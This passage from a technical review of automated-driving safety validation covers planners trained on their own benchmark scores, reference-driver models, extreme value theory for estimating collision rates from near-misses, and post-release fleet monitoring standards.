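- *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) describes two planners that use reinforcement learning. NoRD's reward is PDMS itself, and Qwen-Drive's gives progress, TTC and comfort weights of 6, 4 and 2.

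This is a reasonable way to improve a planner, and the test scenes are separate from the training scenes, but TTC is then no longer an independent check. A good result shows that the planner has learned to satisfy the formula in new scenes. It cannot reveal a danger that the formula leaves out. In the earlier example of two cars 10 metres apart at the same speed, TTC is infinite, so training only on TTC doesn't teach the planner to leave a bigger gap, and the planner will still get a perfect score on a TTC test. Headway or the RSS distance would expose the problem, as long as the developer kept them out of training.

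Xiong and colleagues' results give an example of how specific this learning can be. One version of their system is given everyone's true position and chooses among its plans by forecasting that other vehicles will keep their speed. Switching the forecast to the Intelligent Driver Model raised its score from 62.1 to 65.6 on navhard, which uses the same model to move its vehicles. The score stayed at 95.9 on navtest, which replays recordings, so the switch helped only where the forecast matched the benchmark's traffic.

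Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *GWMDriveVLA* that reinforcement learning raised planners' PDMS but lowered their extended comfort, a measure of consistency between successive plans that PDMS does not include. Some papers report the best of six plans, chosen using the test's own answers. Fu, Guo and colleagues found that this adds 0.90 to 1.34 points, more than the 0.83 points separating the five best earlier planners in their comparison.

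Much of that gain comes from the all-or-nothing terms in the score. For one of the models, 42 percent of the gain came from 1.18 percent of scenes. In those scenes, the best and worst plans stayed within a metre of each other, but their scores differed by at least 50 points. A planner can therefore raise its score a lot by moving just past a threshold, without becoming noticeably safer.

### Would a competent driver have crashed?

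Threat metrics also reach dangerous values in crashes that nobody could have prevented. A reference-driver model helps identify these crashes by simulating a competent driver in the same situation. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation bases the limit of what is preventable on the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*). An amendment sets out two driver models for setting this limit. Waymo has compared its system with its own model, NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict.

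For example, an automated car might be travelling at 25 m/s when another car cuts in ahead of it at a steady 15 m/s. If the reference driver responds after 1 second and then brakes at 8 m/s² (round numbers for illustration, not the regulation's values), the gap shrinks by 10 metres before braking starts and by another 6.25 metres during braking. The reference driver therefore avoids a collision if the other car cuts in at least 16.25 metres ahead.

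| | Cut-in at 12 m, automated car responds after 1 s | Cut-in at 25 m, automated car responds after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when braking starts | 2 m | 5 m |
| BTN when braking starts | 3.1 | 1.25 |
| Automated car | Hits the other car at a closing speed of 8.2 m/s | Hits it at 4.5 m/s |
| Reference driver | Also hits it at 8.2 m/s | Avoids it with 8.75 m to spare |

BTN exceeds 1 before both crashes and is higher in the one that the reference driver could not prevent. The second crash is the planner's fault if the object list contained the other car from the start. If the car appeared on the list a second late, perception caused the delay. The engineer needs the log to check when the car appeared.

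Whether a crash counts as preventable depends on the reference driver. The first crash is unpreventable by the human standard, but a good automated car that responds within 0.2 seconds would need only 8.25 metres to stop and would have avoided it. The simulation also starts the reference driver at the automated car's position and speed, so it would miss earlier planner mistakes, such as spending the previous minute in the other driver's blind spot.

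De Gelder and Op den Camp also let the outcome vary between simulations, as it would with real people. If the response time is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, the driver in the example avoids the collision 7.5 percent of the time at 12 metres, half the time at 16.25 metres and always at 25 metres. They treat "reasonably foreseeable" similarly, as a range of situations that the car will leave only at some very low rate. With two cut-ins per hour and a limit of one cut-in outside the range per 10,000 hours, the range has to include all but 1 in 20,000 cut-ins. Somebody still has to choose that limit and decide how likely avoidance must be before a collision counts as preventable.

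### Planners without an object list

Suppose an end-to-end network drives towards a stationary car, and a BTN calculated from lidar reaches 0.87. The engineer can tell that the driving is dangerous, but the network has no object list from which to calculate a production BTN for comparison. The network may have missed the car, misjudged its speed, or registered it correctly and chosen a bad path.

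Some end-to-end networks also output an object list, but the planner may not rely on it. Dauner and colleagues trained a network called TransFuser with and without its object-detection task, and it scored 84.0 on NAVSIM both times. A correct object list from such a network is therefore weak evidence that the planner took those objects into account.

Vision-language-action models build on networks trained on images and text, and some of them output an explanation along with the planned path, such as that the car is slowing for a braking vehicle ahead. Fu and colleagues tested several of these planners on NAVSIM with degraded camera images. Blurring or dimming the images lowered AutoVLA's score by 7.2 points on average, but lowered the score of the largest version of ReCogDrive by only 1.1. Scores on clean images were a poor guide to scores on degraded ones, and with simulated snow, 17 of the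 55 pairs of planners swapped rank. Fu and colleagues' own planner, DriveBase+, scored 91.3 on clean images and averaged 90.8 over five kinds of degradation, though it had trained on two of them. These scores measure how much worse the driving gets, but they don't identify which part of the network is responsible.

*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that produces written explanations along with its planned paths, on 1,996 recorded clips. Each clip was altered in eight ways, by adding noise or fog or changing the brightness, for a total of 15,968 comparisons. The explanation changed in 34 percent of them, and in those cases the planned path moved 5.3 times as far as in the others. How far the path moved did not depend on how much of the text changed.

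A changed explanation is therefore a useful warning, but finding no change offers little reassurance. Jain and colleagues cite work on the same model in which small changes to the image altered the car's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while the explanation stayed the same.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also had no record of collisions or near-misses, so they measured how far the path moved, not whether it became more dangerous. A shift of several metres may be harmless on an empty road. Calculating BTN along both the original and altered paths would help identify which shifts are harmless.

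Jain and colleagues used a separate vision-language model's description of the scene to filter the paths from an unchanged planner. The description included facts such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. A fixed rule removed any path that contradicted these facts, so an engineer could look up the cause of every intervention. The planner's navhard score rose by 2.4 points. This was 2.0 points higher than the score of a control that changed the same scenes without using the facts, but that difference could be due to chance. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the difference was 3.6 points and statistically significant.

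The idea seems sound, but it depends on correct facts about the scene. The model missed about a third of red lights in real images, and in one in five real scenes it reported a clear road where the car had to stop. A geometric lidar check could measure the free distance to stationary obstacles without a learned component, but it could not detect whether a traffic light is red.

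## Can near-collisions be extrapolated to a collision rate?

Suppose an automated car drives 1,000 hours without a crash. If the acceptance criterion is one collision per million hours, this is almost no evidence that the car meets it, because a car that crashed a hundred times as often as the criterion allows would still complete 1,000 hours without a crash nine times out of ten. But the logs may contain a hundred encounters in which BTN passed 0.4, and a few in which it passed 0.7. Extreme value theory (EVT) estimates how often BTN would pass 1 from how quickly such events become rarer as they become more severe.

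Extreme value theory comes from civil engineering. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) gives the example of a coastal barrier that has to last 100 years when only 10 years of sea-level measurements exist. The designers fit a curve to the highest levels in those 10 years and extend it to levels nobody has measured yet.

### From a hundred peaks to one collision

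Peaks over threshold is the version that suits driving data best. The engineer first reduces each encounter to its peak, the highest BTN it reached. A car that logs 40 values a second produces 120 during three seconds of braking, and counting these as separate events would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. One rule is to keep only peaks that are at least 30 seconds apart. The engineer then chooses a threshold u and drops every peak below it, because ordinary driving is a poor guide to extremes.

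Under fairly general conditions, the peaks above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. The probability that such a peak exceeds the threshold by more than y is

P = (1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far peaks typically rise above the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly peaks become rarer as they get more severe. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each equal increase in BTN cuts the number of peaks above that level by the same factor. Severe peaks are more common than this when ξ is positive and less common when it is negative, in which case BTN also has an upper limit of u − σ/ξ.

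For example, 1,000 hours of data might contain 100 peaks above a BTN threshold of 0.4, with a scale of 0.1. A BTN of 1 is 0.6 above the threshold, so if the shape is zero, P is e^(−6), or about 0.0025. Peaks above the threshold occur 0.1 times an hour, so BTN exceeds 1 about 0.00025 times an hour, or once in 4,000 hours. The next table gives the results for other shapes.

| Shape | Expected peaks above 0.6, out of 100 | Highest possible BTN | BTN passes 1 about once in |
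|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | No limit | 1,100 hours |
| 0 | 14 | No limit | 4,000 hours |
| −0.1 | 11 | 1.40 | 95,000 hours |
| −0.15 | 9 | 1.07 | 46 million hours |
| −0.2 | 8 | 0.90 | Never |

These curves are almost identical over the range of the data. The difference between 14 and 9 peaks above 0.6 in the log could easily be luck, but 14 fits a car that runs out of braking every 4,000 hours, and 9 fits one that does so every 46 million hours. With 100 peaks, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.09, so an engineer who estimates −0.1 cannot rule out 0 or −0.2.

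More data narrows the confidence interval, but slowly. With 10,000 peaks from 100,000 hours and an estimated shape of −0.1, the 95 percent confidence interval for the time between exceedances runs from roughly 44,000 to 208,000 hours, a factor of almost five. Counting exceedances directly over the same 100,000 hours would be much less precise, because there would probably be only about one, and the interval around a count of one spans a factor of 220. EVT therefore gives a more precise estimate from the same driving, provided that the curve keeps its form beyond the data. For validation, the pessimistic end of the interval should be compared with the acceptance criterion, because the best estimate may be far from the true value.

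An older version, called block maxima, splits the driving data into equal blocks, keeps only the highest value from each and fits a related distribution. It discards useful data when several severe events fall into the same block.

A BTN above 1 also doesn't always lead to a collision, since the car may still steer away or the car ahead may speed up. In Åsljung's simulations of cars cutting in, calculating the BTN afterwards from the recorded movements gave a quarter as many failures as the predictive version, which assumed constant acceleration.

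### Why TTC predicts no collisions at all

The main evidence from driving data comes from three papers led by Åsljung, which are all reprinted in full in *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), the final report of a Swedish research project. The first compares TTC with BTN on about 21,000 km of driving, mainly in Sweden. It used human drivers so that the estimates could be compared with accident statistics. A rough figure for the average driver was one rear-end collision per 3 million km.

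TTC failed the test because its shape parameter was so negative that the fitted curve levelled off between 1 and 2 seconds. Even the pessimistic end of the confidence interval implied that the cars would never collide. BTN gave a finite answer, with a lower limit of 120,000 km between collisions. Showing the same thing by driving without a collision would take 360,000 km, 17 times the distance driven to collect the data. However, the average driver goes 25 times as far as BTN's lower limit between collisions.

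Nilsson and colleagues blame TTC's dependence on speed. A car that closes at 2 m/s on another car 2 metres ahead has a TTC of one second, and so does a car that closes at 20 m/s from 20 metres. To avoid a collision, the first driver must brake at 1 m/s² and the second at 10 m/s², which is about as hard as a good car can brake. Most of the 1,000 lowest TTC values in a later, larger dataset came from cars driving at less than 10 m/s. The curve therefore described drivers creeping forward in queues, who rarely hit the car ahead.

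TTC is useful for some kinds of crash. Nilsson and colleagues cite a simulator study of overtaking, with nearly 1,300 manoeuvres and nine head-on collisions, in which TTC predicted the number of collisions well. An overtaking driver needs a certain amount of time to get back into lane, so a given TTC means roughly the same danger each time. EVT needs a metric with that property because it treats two events with the same value as equally close to a collision.

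### 250,000 kilometres of test driving

The other two papers use about 250,000 km of driving in Europe, with a focus on Germany and Sweden. A forward radar and camera supplied the positions and speeds. The calculation assumed 9.82 m/s² of available braking and gave around 130,000 BTN peaks. For one paper, the researchers checked the 1,400 highest peaks against video and removed those caused by data errors, since a few false peaks at the top can distort the whole curve.

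Everything then depended on the threshold. In theory, the shape should stay constant above any threshold that is high enough, so the usual advice is to take the lowest one from which it does. The researchers found three candidates:

| BTN threshold | Estimated distance between rear-end collisions |
|---|---|
| 0.206 | 1.5 million km |
| 0.26 | 5.7 million km |
| 0.351 | Over 10 billion km |

These estimates come from the same drivers and kilometres. Only about 0.1 percent of the peaks exceed the highest threshold, and several of those cluster around a BTN of 0.55, which makes the curve bend towards a limit.

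For the journal version, Nilsson and colleagues used three algorithms to choose the threshold. Two search for a range where the shape estimate is stable, and the third searches for the threshold at which the fitted curve best matches the peaks. The resulting thresholds were 0.337, 0.170 and 0.190. At 0.337, 176 peaks remain and the estimated shape is −0.09. At 0.170, 5,429 peaks remain and the estimated shape is 0.10. The algorithms make the process repeatable, which a manufacturer with many datasets needs, but they don't show which result is right.

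The paper's best-known result is that EVT needs 45 times less driving than a collision-free test. This figure comes from the threshold of 0.337, where the data showed with 95 percent confidence that the distance between collisions was at least 3.74 million km. A collision-free test would need 11.2 million km to show this. At the threshold of 0.170, the lower limit on the distance between collisions is 1.22 million km and the saving is a factor of about 15. At 0.26, the saving is a factor of about 10. A tenfold saving would still be very useful, but a developer who quotes the factor of 45 has chosen the threshold that gives the most favorable result for the car.

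### Does the estimate match real crash rates?

Nilsson and colleagues compare their estimates with German statistics for 2014. Vehicles drove about 740 billion km that year and had 2.4 million accidents, of which almost 16 percent were rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance by those 384,000 collisions gives 1.93 million km per collision. They double this to 3.85 million km, reasoning that each collision involves two vehicles but only one causes it.

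The doubling looks like a mistake, because 384,000 is the number of accidents, not vehicles, and in each accident one car ran into another. The average driver therefore causes a rear-end collision about every 1.9 million km.

The paper's claim that every BTN interval contains the true rate depends on which reference figure is used. The claim holds for 3.85 million km, but only narrowly at the threshold of 0.337, where the interval starts at 3.74 million. A reference of 1.93 million km is below the intervals for 0.337 and 0.351 (which starts at 2.8 million), but within those for 0.170 and 0.26.

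Nilsson and colleagues suggest that the highest peaks point to so few collisions because the drivers were trained and rested, and so may have been better than average. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot distinguish careful drivers from a method that underestimates risk. Doing so would require a group of drivers whose own collision rate is known, and measuring a rate of one collision per 2 million km takes a lot of driving.

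The researchers also suspect that the data contain two kinds of event. Moderate peaks suggest more collisions than average and severe ones suggest far fewer, perhaps because people pay more attention once a situation becomes frightening. The researchers expect a smaller difference in automated cars, which are never distracted, but they did not test any.

### Results from assisted and automated cars

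Later studies have examined systems closer to those that need validating. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (SAFECOMP 2025 workshops), Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) applied EVT to BTN in field data from Volvo cars. They weighed several criteria to choose the threshold and obtained a mean time between failures with a confidence interval. Törngren, a co-author, also helped to propose using threat metrics to validate learned components. The method estimates the failure rate of the whole vehicle, which is what a release decision needs, but it does not isolate the contribution of the perception network or the planner.

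Morando's *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)* compares ACC with human driving, using the block maxima of BTN from a small open dataset. ACC appeared riskier, which Morando attributes to a human baseline of cautious driving that may not be typical of real traffic. A relative estimate like this avoids some problems with absolute collision rates, since errors that affect both groups equally cancel out. But the choice of baseline can determine whether a system looks safe.

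Pedestrian interactions are a harder test of extrapolation. *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* applies the peaks-over-threshold method to two datasets that automated vehicles collected at three locations in the United States and Singapore. It estimates 2.3 to 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million km.

That seems too high for a mature system. At this rate, there would be 23 to 37 collisions with pedestrians over the 9.9 million km in Waymo's 2020 data, which contains 18 real contacts of all kinds, or 47 including simulated ones. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the cars and streets differ, but it suggests that a rate estimated for one system can't be assumed to hold for another.

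### Crashes with nothing leading up to them

EVT works when mild and severe events share their causes. A human driver who looks away for half a second many times a day will look away for one second less often, and for three seconds very rarely. The half-second lapses produce moderate BTN peaks, and the frequency of these peaks is evidence of how often the longer lapses occur.

A perception network can fail without any such gradual progression. If it misses a stationary vehicle, the production BTN stays at zero until the impact, as in the earlier example. Earlier drives give no warning either, because perception worked during them.

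Suppose that ordinary car-following produces the peaks in the first table, with a shape of −0.1, giving an estimate of one collision in 95,000 hours. Suppose also that perception completely misses a vehicle ahead once in 1,000 hours, and that the automated car hits one in ten of these vehicles while the rest drive off in time. The true collision rate is then about one in 9,000 hours, ten times the estimated rate. A 1,000-hour test has a 90 percent chance of containing no crash from a miss, and the fitted curve would still look good.

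Nilsson and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that the method covers only causes that are "visible in the threat measure". These include inattention and small safety margins, but probably not heart attacks. For automated cars, they expect late detections to be visible, but not the failure of a single control unit when a backup takes over. Åsljung later made visibility a requirement, stating that the metric should be above zero in every situation that could lead to a failure.

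Tests with human drivers understate how serious missed vehicles are for learned perception. If the radar and camera overlooked 1 percent of vehicles in that study, the estimate would be off by roughly 1 percent, because the drivers were watching the road and braked anyway. When an automated car overlooks 1 percent of vehicles, the same fault that removes the peak from the log also causes the crash. Checking video of the highest peaks can remove false ones but can't recover those the system never recorded. Good agreement with human crash statistics is therefore weak evidence that the method works for a car that relies on its own object list.

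Extrapolating from near-collisions may give a badly wrong collision rate if the two happen in different situations. Nilsson and colleagues describe Jonasson and Rootzén's analysis of the 100-car study, a large American recording of everyday driving that included 14 rear-end collisions and 384 near-collisions. Almost all the collisions happened in slow traffic, and the near-collisions in free-flowing traffic. The rate extrapolated from the near-collisions was 175 times lower than the actual one. The mismatch may not be the only cause, because poor radar data left only 29 usable near-collisions and the metric was TTC. An error that large would be disastrous in a safety case, and nobody would have noticed it without the 14 collisions.

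### What an independent metric gets back

One response is to calculate BTN from measurements independent of production perception, such as the geometric lidar check. The missed vehicle then produces a peak in BTN even when it drives off in time to avoid a collision. In the example, these harmless misses are nine times as common as collisions caused by the same kind of miss, so 10,000 hours of driving would contain about nine harmless misses.

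This helps only if the engineer separates the nine events from the ordinary peaks. The same 10,000 hours contain about 1,000 ordinary peaks, so adding nine more would barely change the fitted curve. The engineer can identify the nine by comparing the independent BTN with the production BTN. Nine events are too few to fit a separate curve but enough to estimate a rough miss rate, which the engineer can multiply by the probability that a miss leads to a crash.

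However, an independent BTN provides useful near-collisions only when something other than the automated car prevents the crash. If a missed vehicle is stationary and nobody intervenes, BTN rises through 0.5 and 0.9 to 1 within a few seconds, and the encounter ends in a collision every time. EVT then has no milder encounters of the same kind to extrapolate from, so it does not reduce the driving required. To show with 95 percent confidence that such misses occur less than once per 100,000 hours, the developer still needs 300,000 hours without one, by the same formula as for collisions.

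Another reply is that engineers can extrapolate to errors by the component instead of collisions, if they can measure how close the component came to making an error. Betschinske and colleagues describe a proposal by Stellet and colleagues to combine the system's own threat assessment with a reference assessment in a single error score, then apply EVT to the score to estimate how often the system will intervene falsely. This resembles the comparison of production and independent BTN, but adds a statistical method for the rare large differences.

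*A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (Betschinske et al., 2024) applies the same idea to systems that brake or steer in an emergency. The method first assesses whether the system behaved correctly, then uses its Intervention Proximity Metric to measure how close each incorrect case came to triggering an intervention. It extrapolates from false alarms that almost made the car brake to ones that would, so a field test without a single false intervention can still provide an estimate of how often they occur.

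EVT suits false interventions fairly well, because the software's data can show when a phantom object nearly triggered the brakes. Missed objects are more difficult, but some of them also vary in severity. An engineer could record the independent BTN when a stationary vehicle first appears on the production object list. At 25 m/s and with 8 m/s² of braking available, detection at 150 metres gives a BTN of 0.26, and detection at 45 metres gives 0.87. A value above 1 means the detection came too late to stop. Rain or a small, distant target would produce the whole range of values, and the tail could be extrapolated.

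A student thesis, *Risk Estimation for Perception Failures in Automated Driving*, took a similar approach in the CARLA driving simulator. It trained an object detector on simulated scenes, collected the detector's errors, and compared several extreme value models of those errors, including models of how the extremes depend on the car's speed. A simulator is a convenient starting point because it supplies the true position of every object.

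Redefining the failure does not help with objects that the network cannot recognise at any distance. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 stationary vehicles, and the scores at first detection extrapolate to one late detection in 10 million. Suppose also that one stationary vehicle in 20,000 is an overturned truck, which the network never detects. There is a 61 percent chance that the sample contains no overturned truck. The estimated failure rate is then 500 times too low, and adding more promptly detected cars and vans to the sample would not reveal the error.

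So the replies recover a useful part of what EVT loses on learned components. They cover late detections, phantoms, and misses that happened to end well, but not all-or-nothing failures, such as those caused by an unfamiliar type of object. Those failures are a large part of why learned components are hard to validate.

### Why field tests remain necessary

Betschinske and colleagues judge extreme value analysis more favourably than most of the other shortcuts they reviewed. They call it very promising because it gives a number, needs less driving than ordinary hypothesis tests, and has no major missing step. The literature lacks guidance on details such as which metric to choose. Their main worry is whether the mathematical conditions hold in a given case. They could not assess this in general because it depends on the system, the data and the metric.

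They also ask how much access to the software each method needs. The two proposals for emergency systems calculate their scores from internal signals, so a carmaker that buys a sealed system from a supplier could not use them. A metric of observable behaviour, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian, works even with a sealed system. However, the metrics that an outsider can calculate help least in identifying which learned component failed, and metrics that do identify it require the cooperation of the component's maker.

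The alternatives have larger gaps. Replaying old recordings through new software works as long as only the software changes. If the camera is replaced or moved, the recordings no longer represent what the car would measure. Betschinske and colleagues found a 2021 press release about a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but no published detail on how it works. Driving test cars on especially difficult routes should produce failures sooner, but to correct the result for ordinary traffic, engineers would need to know how every relevant condition is distributed, and no published study has tried it.

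Simulation allows a developer to avoid extrapolation. Åsljung's 2022 thesis also studies subset simulation, which runs a batch of random scenarios, keeps the tenth or so that came closest to a crash, creates variations of those, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth, five rounds reach events with a probability of one in 100,000 after about 5,000 runs. Random sampling would take 10 million runs to produce a hundred such events. The choice of threat metric matters less than in EVT, because the method uses only how the metric ranks the scenarios, not its exact values. But the result applies to the simulated world, and if the simulator does not reproduce the way a network fails when it encounters an overturned truck, the search will not find that failure.

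Scenario-based testing, the most popular alternative, has a related weakness. Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed level at which a set of scenarios counts as complete, and they doubt that any description of scenarios can include every influence in real traffic. There is also no direct way to convert the number of scenarios passed into kilometres of driving, so it is hard to say how much field testing they replace.

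Betschinske and colleagues see no full replacement for field tests, since none of the approaches is both widely accepted and fully worked out. They suggest combining several, for example by replaying recordings from difficult routes and estimating the rates of separate events in the chain that leads to a failure. Extreme value theory differs somewhat from simulation because its input is field data. It can reduce the distance a car has to drive. In the best study so far, which covered rear-end collisions with a human at the wheel, the reduction was by a factor of perhaps 10 or 15.

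## Can threat metrics catch a faulty release in a fleet already on the road?

A release test at 95 percent confidence has a one in twenty chance of passing a system that is exactly at the safety limit. A developer who retrains a network every month takes that chance with each release, rather than once as with a machine that never changes. If all twelve releases in a year were exactly at the limit, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one passed. Road conditions can also change after a release.

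*A Risk Reducing Fleet Monitor for Automated Vehicles Based on Extreme Value Theory*, a paper by Åsljung, Zandén and Fredriksson in the 2022 thesis, proposes using near-collisions to detect a faulty release, because waiting until it has crashed too often would harm other people. The monitor determines whether the whole fleet should keep driving and does not brake individual vehicles.

### How the fleet monitor works

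Each car calculates BTN as it drives, and the monitor collects the peaks. A decision about the fleet can wait a few seconds, so the monitor can use a retrospective BTN, based on what the other driver did, as well as a predictive one.

The monitor then fits a tail to the highest peaks, as in the previous section, and calculates the average time between failures, where a failure is a BTN above 1. The estimate depends heavily on the threshold, and a company with a new release on the road has a motive to choose one that makes the release look safer. The company should therefore fix the rule for choosing the threshold before launch. Åsljung lists better automatic threshold selection as future work.

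The monitor then runs a statistical test and repeats it as data arrive, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Medical researchers know this problem well, because they also check on trials that are still running. If a harmless drug has a 5 percent chance of looking harmful at any one check, the chance that it looks harmful at least once grows with the number of checks. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that ten evenly spaced checks at the 5 percent level give about a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and twenty give about 25 percent.

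Sequential testing limits false alarms from repeated checks by making each check stricter. Pocock's method (1977) uses the same limit every time, about 1 percent per check for ten checks. O'Brien and Fleming's method (1979) is very strict at first and relaxes later. Åsljung cites both. For a fleet, the constant limit looks like the better fit because stopping a bad release early prevents most of the avoidable harm.

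The last step is to stop operation if the test shows that the fleet is not meeting its safety requirement. In a simple version of this stopping rule, operation stops when the whole confidence interval for the time between failures lies below the minimum set by the acceptance criterion.

### The simulated cut-ins

Åsljung and two co-authors tried the monitor in a simulated field test in which other cars cut in ahead of a car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. Åsljung chose this function because it is simple and transparent. They compared the monitor with a reactive one that counts actual failures. The near-collision monitor was much quicker to stop functions that missed the requirement, which reduced the risk that road users bear before somebody withdraws the release (the risk exposure). The thesis overview calls the reduction significant but gives no figure.

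For a rough estimate of the time saved, suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10 hours a day, the criterion is one collision per million hours, and a faulty release crashes once in 95,000 hours. If the release's BTN peaks follow the curve from the previous section with a shape of −0.1, the fleet records 1,000 peaks above 0.4 every day. Engineers check the data once a day and stop the fleet if a release that just meets the criterion would produce data this bad less than 0.5 percent of the time. By the fifth day, there is a more than 90 percent chance that they have stopped it, and the release has caused half a collision on average. Applying the same 0.5 percent limit to collisions usually requires about three of them, which would take about a month with this release.

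Those five days amount to 50,000 hours of driving. A new operator with 50 cars would need 100 days to collect that many. If it retrains every month, it will replace the release before the monitor has enough data to show whether the release is faulty.

The choice between the two versions of BTN also mattered. The predictive one, which assumes constant acceleration, gave four times as many failures as the other. For example, a car is driving at 25 m/s when another cuts in 14 metres ahead at 15 m/s. The second car brakes at 5 m/s² for half a second, then continues at 12.5 m/s. While it is braking, the predictive BTN assumes that it will keep braking. If the first car can brake at up to 8 m/s², its predictive BTN is 1.07, which counts as a failure. The recorded motion shows that braking at 5.3 m/s² would have been enough, which gives a BTN of 0.67.

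If a metric overestimates the failure rate by a factor of four, a release with one real failure per 2 million hours would appear to have one per 500,000. A monitor with a limit of one per million hours would then stop the release, even though its real failure rate is half the limit. In the simulations, the retrospective version of the metric reduced risk about as much as the predictive one and overestimated the failure rate less, so it looks like the better choice for a monitor, at least for cut-ins.

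None of this is evidence about a neural network, because the cruise control function has no camera network that could overlook a truck. Cut-ins also produce a gradually rising threat, which extreme value theory handles well. A monitor that gets its distance measurements from production perception would still not detect the missed vehicles described in the previous section.

Åsljung named a larger field test as the next step, partly to find out whether the monitor works as well on the road as in simulation. Nobody appears to have published one. The closest later work is the Volvo field study by Wu and colleagues, which was meant to support decisions about deployment. A monitor would have to repeat that kind of estimate while the fleet drives and remain useful despite false alarms.

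### Comparing two releases

If engineers calculate the same metric in the same way before and after a software change, errors that affect both results equally cancel out, as in Morando's comparison of cruise control with human driving. It is therefore much safer to claim that the new release has 20 percent more severe peaks than the old one than to claim that it crashes once in 3 million hours.

The comparison can still be badly wrong if the two releases drove in different places. In this invented example, a fleet expanded onto freeways at about the time of an update. A severe peak is an independent BTN peak above 0.5.

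| | Old release | New release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in cities | 50,000 | 20,000 | |
| Severe peaks per 1,000 city hours | 20 | 24 | +20% |
| Hours on freeways | 50,000 | 80,000 | |
| Severe peaks per 1,000 freeway hours | 5 | 6 | +20% |
| Severe peaks per 1,000 hours overall | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |

The overall figure improved by 23 percent, even though the new release is worse on both kinds of road, because the fleet spent more of its time where severe peaks are rare. Matching by road type correctly shows a 20 percent increase in the rate of severe peaks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 10 to 31 percent if the peaks are independent. The comparison also needs to be matched for weather and traffic.

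It's better to avoid the mismatch from the start, which a company can do by installing the new release on a randomly chosen half of its cars and running both halves in the same city during the same weeks. Rain, holidays and roadworks then affect both releases about equally, as do conditions that nobody recorded.

The source of the metric matters even more here than in a single measurement. Suppose both releases get into 1,000 dangerous encounters over the same number of hours, but the old network reports the other vehicle in 990 of them and the new one in only 940. A count based on the production object list would fall by 5 percent, which looks like an improvement even though the new network misses more of the dangerous encounters. Matching the routes does not fix this, because the update changes the network that the count depends on. A count based on an independent BTN would be 1,000 both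 times, provided that its sensors and software stayed the same.

If an update replaces only the perception network, and severe peaks rise by 20 percent under matched conditions, the new network is very probably the cause. But it could cause the rise without perceiving worse than the old one. For example, it might report objects from further away, which would make the unchanged planner brake earlier and more often, so that the cars behind get too close. If the update also changes the planner, as it must with an end-to-end network, engineers can attribute the rise only to the release as a whole.

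Counting probable misses, where the independent BTN is high and the production BTN is low, helps distinguish a perception fault from a change in the planner. A rise from 10 such cases to 30 over the same number of matched hours is unlikely to be chance and would be hard to attribute to the planner. However, a change in the planner could still lead the car into more places where objects are hard to see, so the comparison also needs to match the number of encounters with such objects.

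Someone then has to review individual events. In ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Backhouse, of Zenseact, describes an approach that uses "validators" to judge in hindsight whether the system made the right decision, and field monitoring to look for remaining weaknesses. Backhouse adds that the more slowly the risk from a fault increases, the more opportunity there is to correct the behaviour before the risk becomes unacceptable. This is a reason to track trends in a metric as well as whether it crosses its limit.

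### What standards and regulators ask for

Several standards and rules now cover monitoring after release, and most of them leave the choice of metric to somebody else.

An independent threat metric fits most naturally into UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. The standard uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that test particular claims in the safety case. A developer might claim, for example, that perception reports stationary vehicles in time for moderate braking. The indicator could be the share of stationary vehicles for which the independent BTN passes 0.5 before the vehicle appears on the production list, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the fleet exceeds that limit, the result casts doubt on the claim even if nobody has crashed. But UL 4600 leaves the developer to devise such an indicator.

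ISO 21448 also requires monitoring during operation but, as Åsljung points out, does not explicitly suggest how to do it efficiently and safely. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends monitoring to learned components. Its measures during operation can lead to retraining and a new safety assessment.

| Document or scheme | What it covers after release | Names threat metrics? | Requires independence from production perception? |
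|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Indicators tied to claims in the safety case | Leaves the choice to the developer | No |
| ISO 21448 | Monitoring for new hazards and false assumptions | No prescribed metric | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Monitoring and updating of AI components | No prescribed metric | No |
| SAE J3237 | Definitions of operational safety metrics | Yes, they are its subject | No |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | In-service monitoring and reports to authorities | No prescribed metric | No |
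| British in-use monitoring | Government oversight of authorised vehicles | Not settled | Not settled |

SAE J3237 comes closest to the subject, since it deals with metrics such as violations of a minimum safe distance. Without a shared definition, two companies that both report "TTC violations" may mean different things, but having one does not make the inputs trustworthy. The UN regulation concentrates on occurrences that manufacturers have to report, such as collisions, which is closer to the reactive monitoring that Åsljung wanted to improve on.

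British practice is still developing under the Automated Vehicles Act of 2024. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, which the transport research organisation TRL wrote with the planned in-use regulator in mind, argues that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough. It recommends combining lagging indicators, such as collisions, with leading ones. Threat metrics would be obvious candidates for the leading indicators.

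An industry best practice, AVSC00011202307, also calls for developers to monitor fleet performance continuously and make improvements promptly when problems arise, according to AutoVision News.

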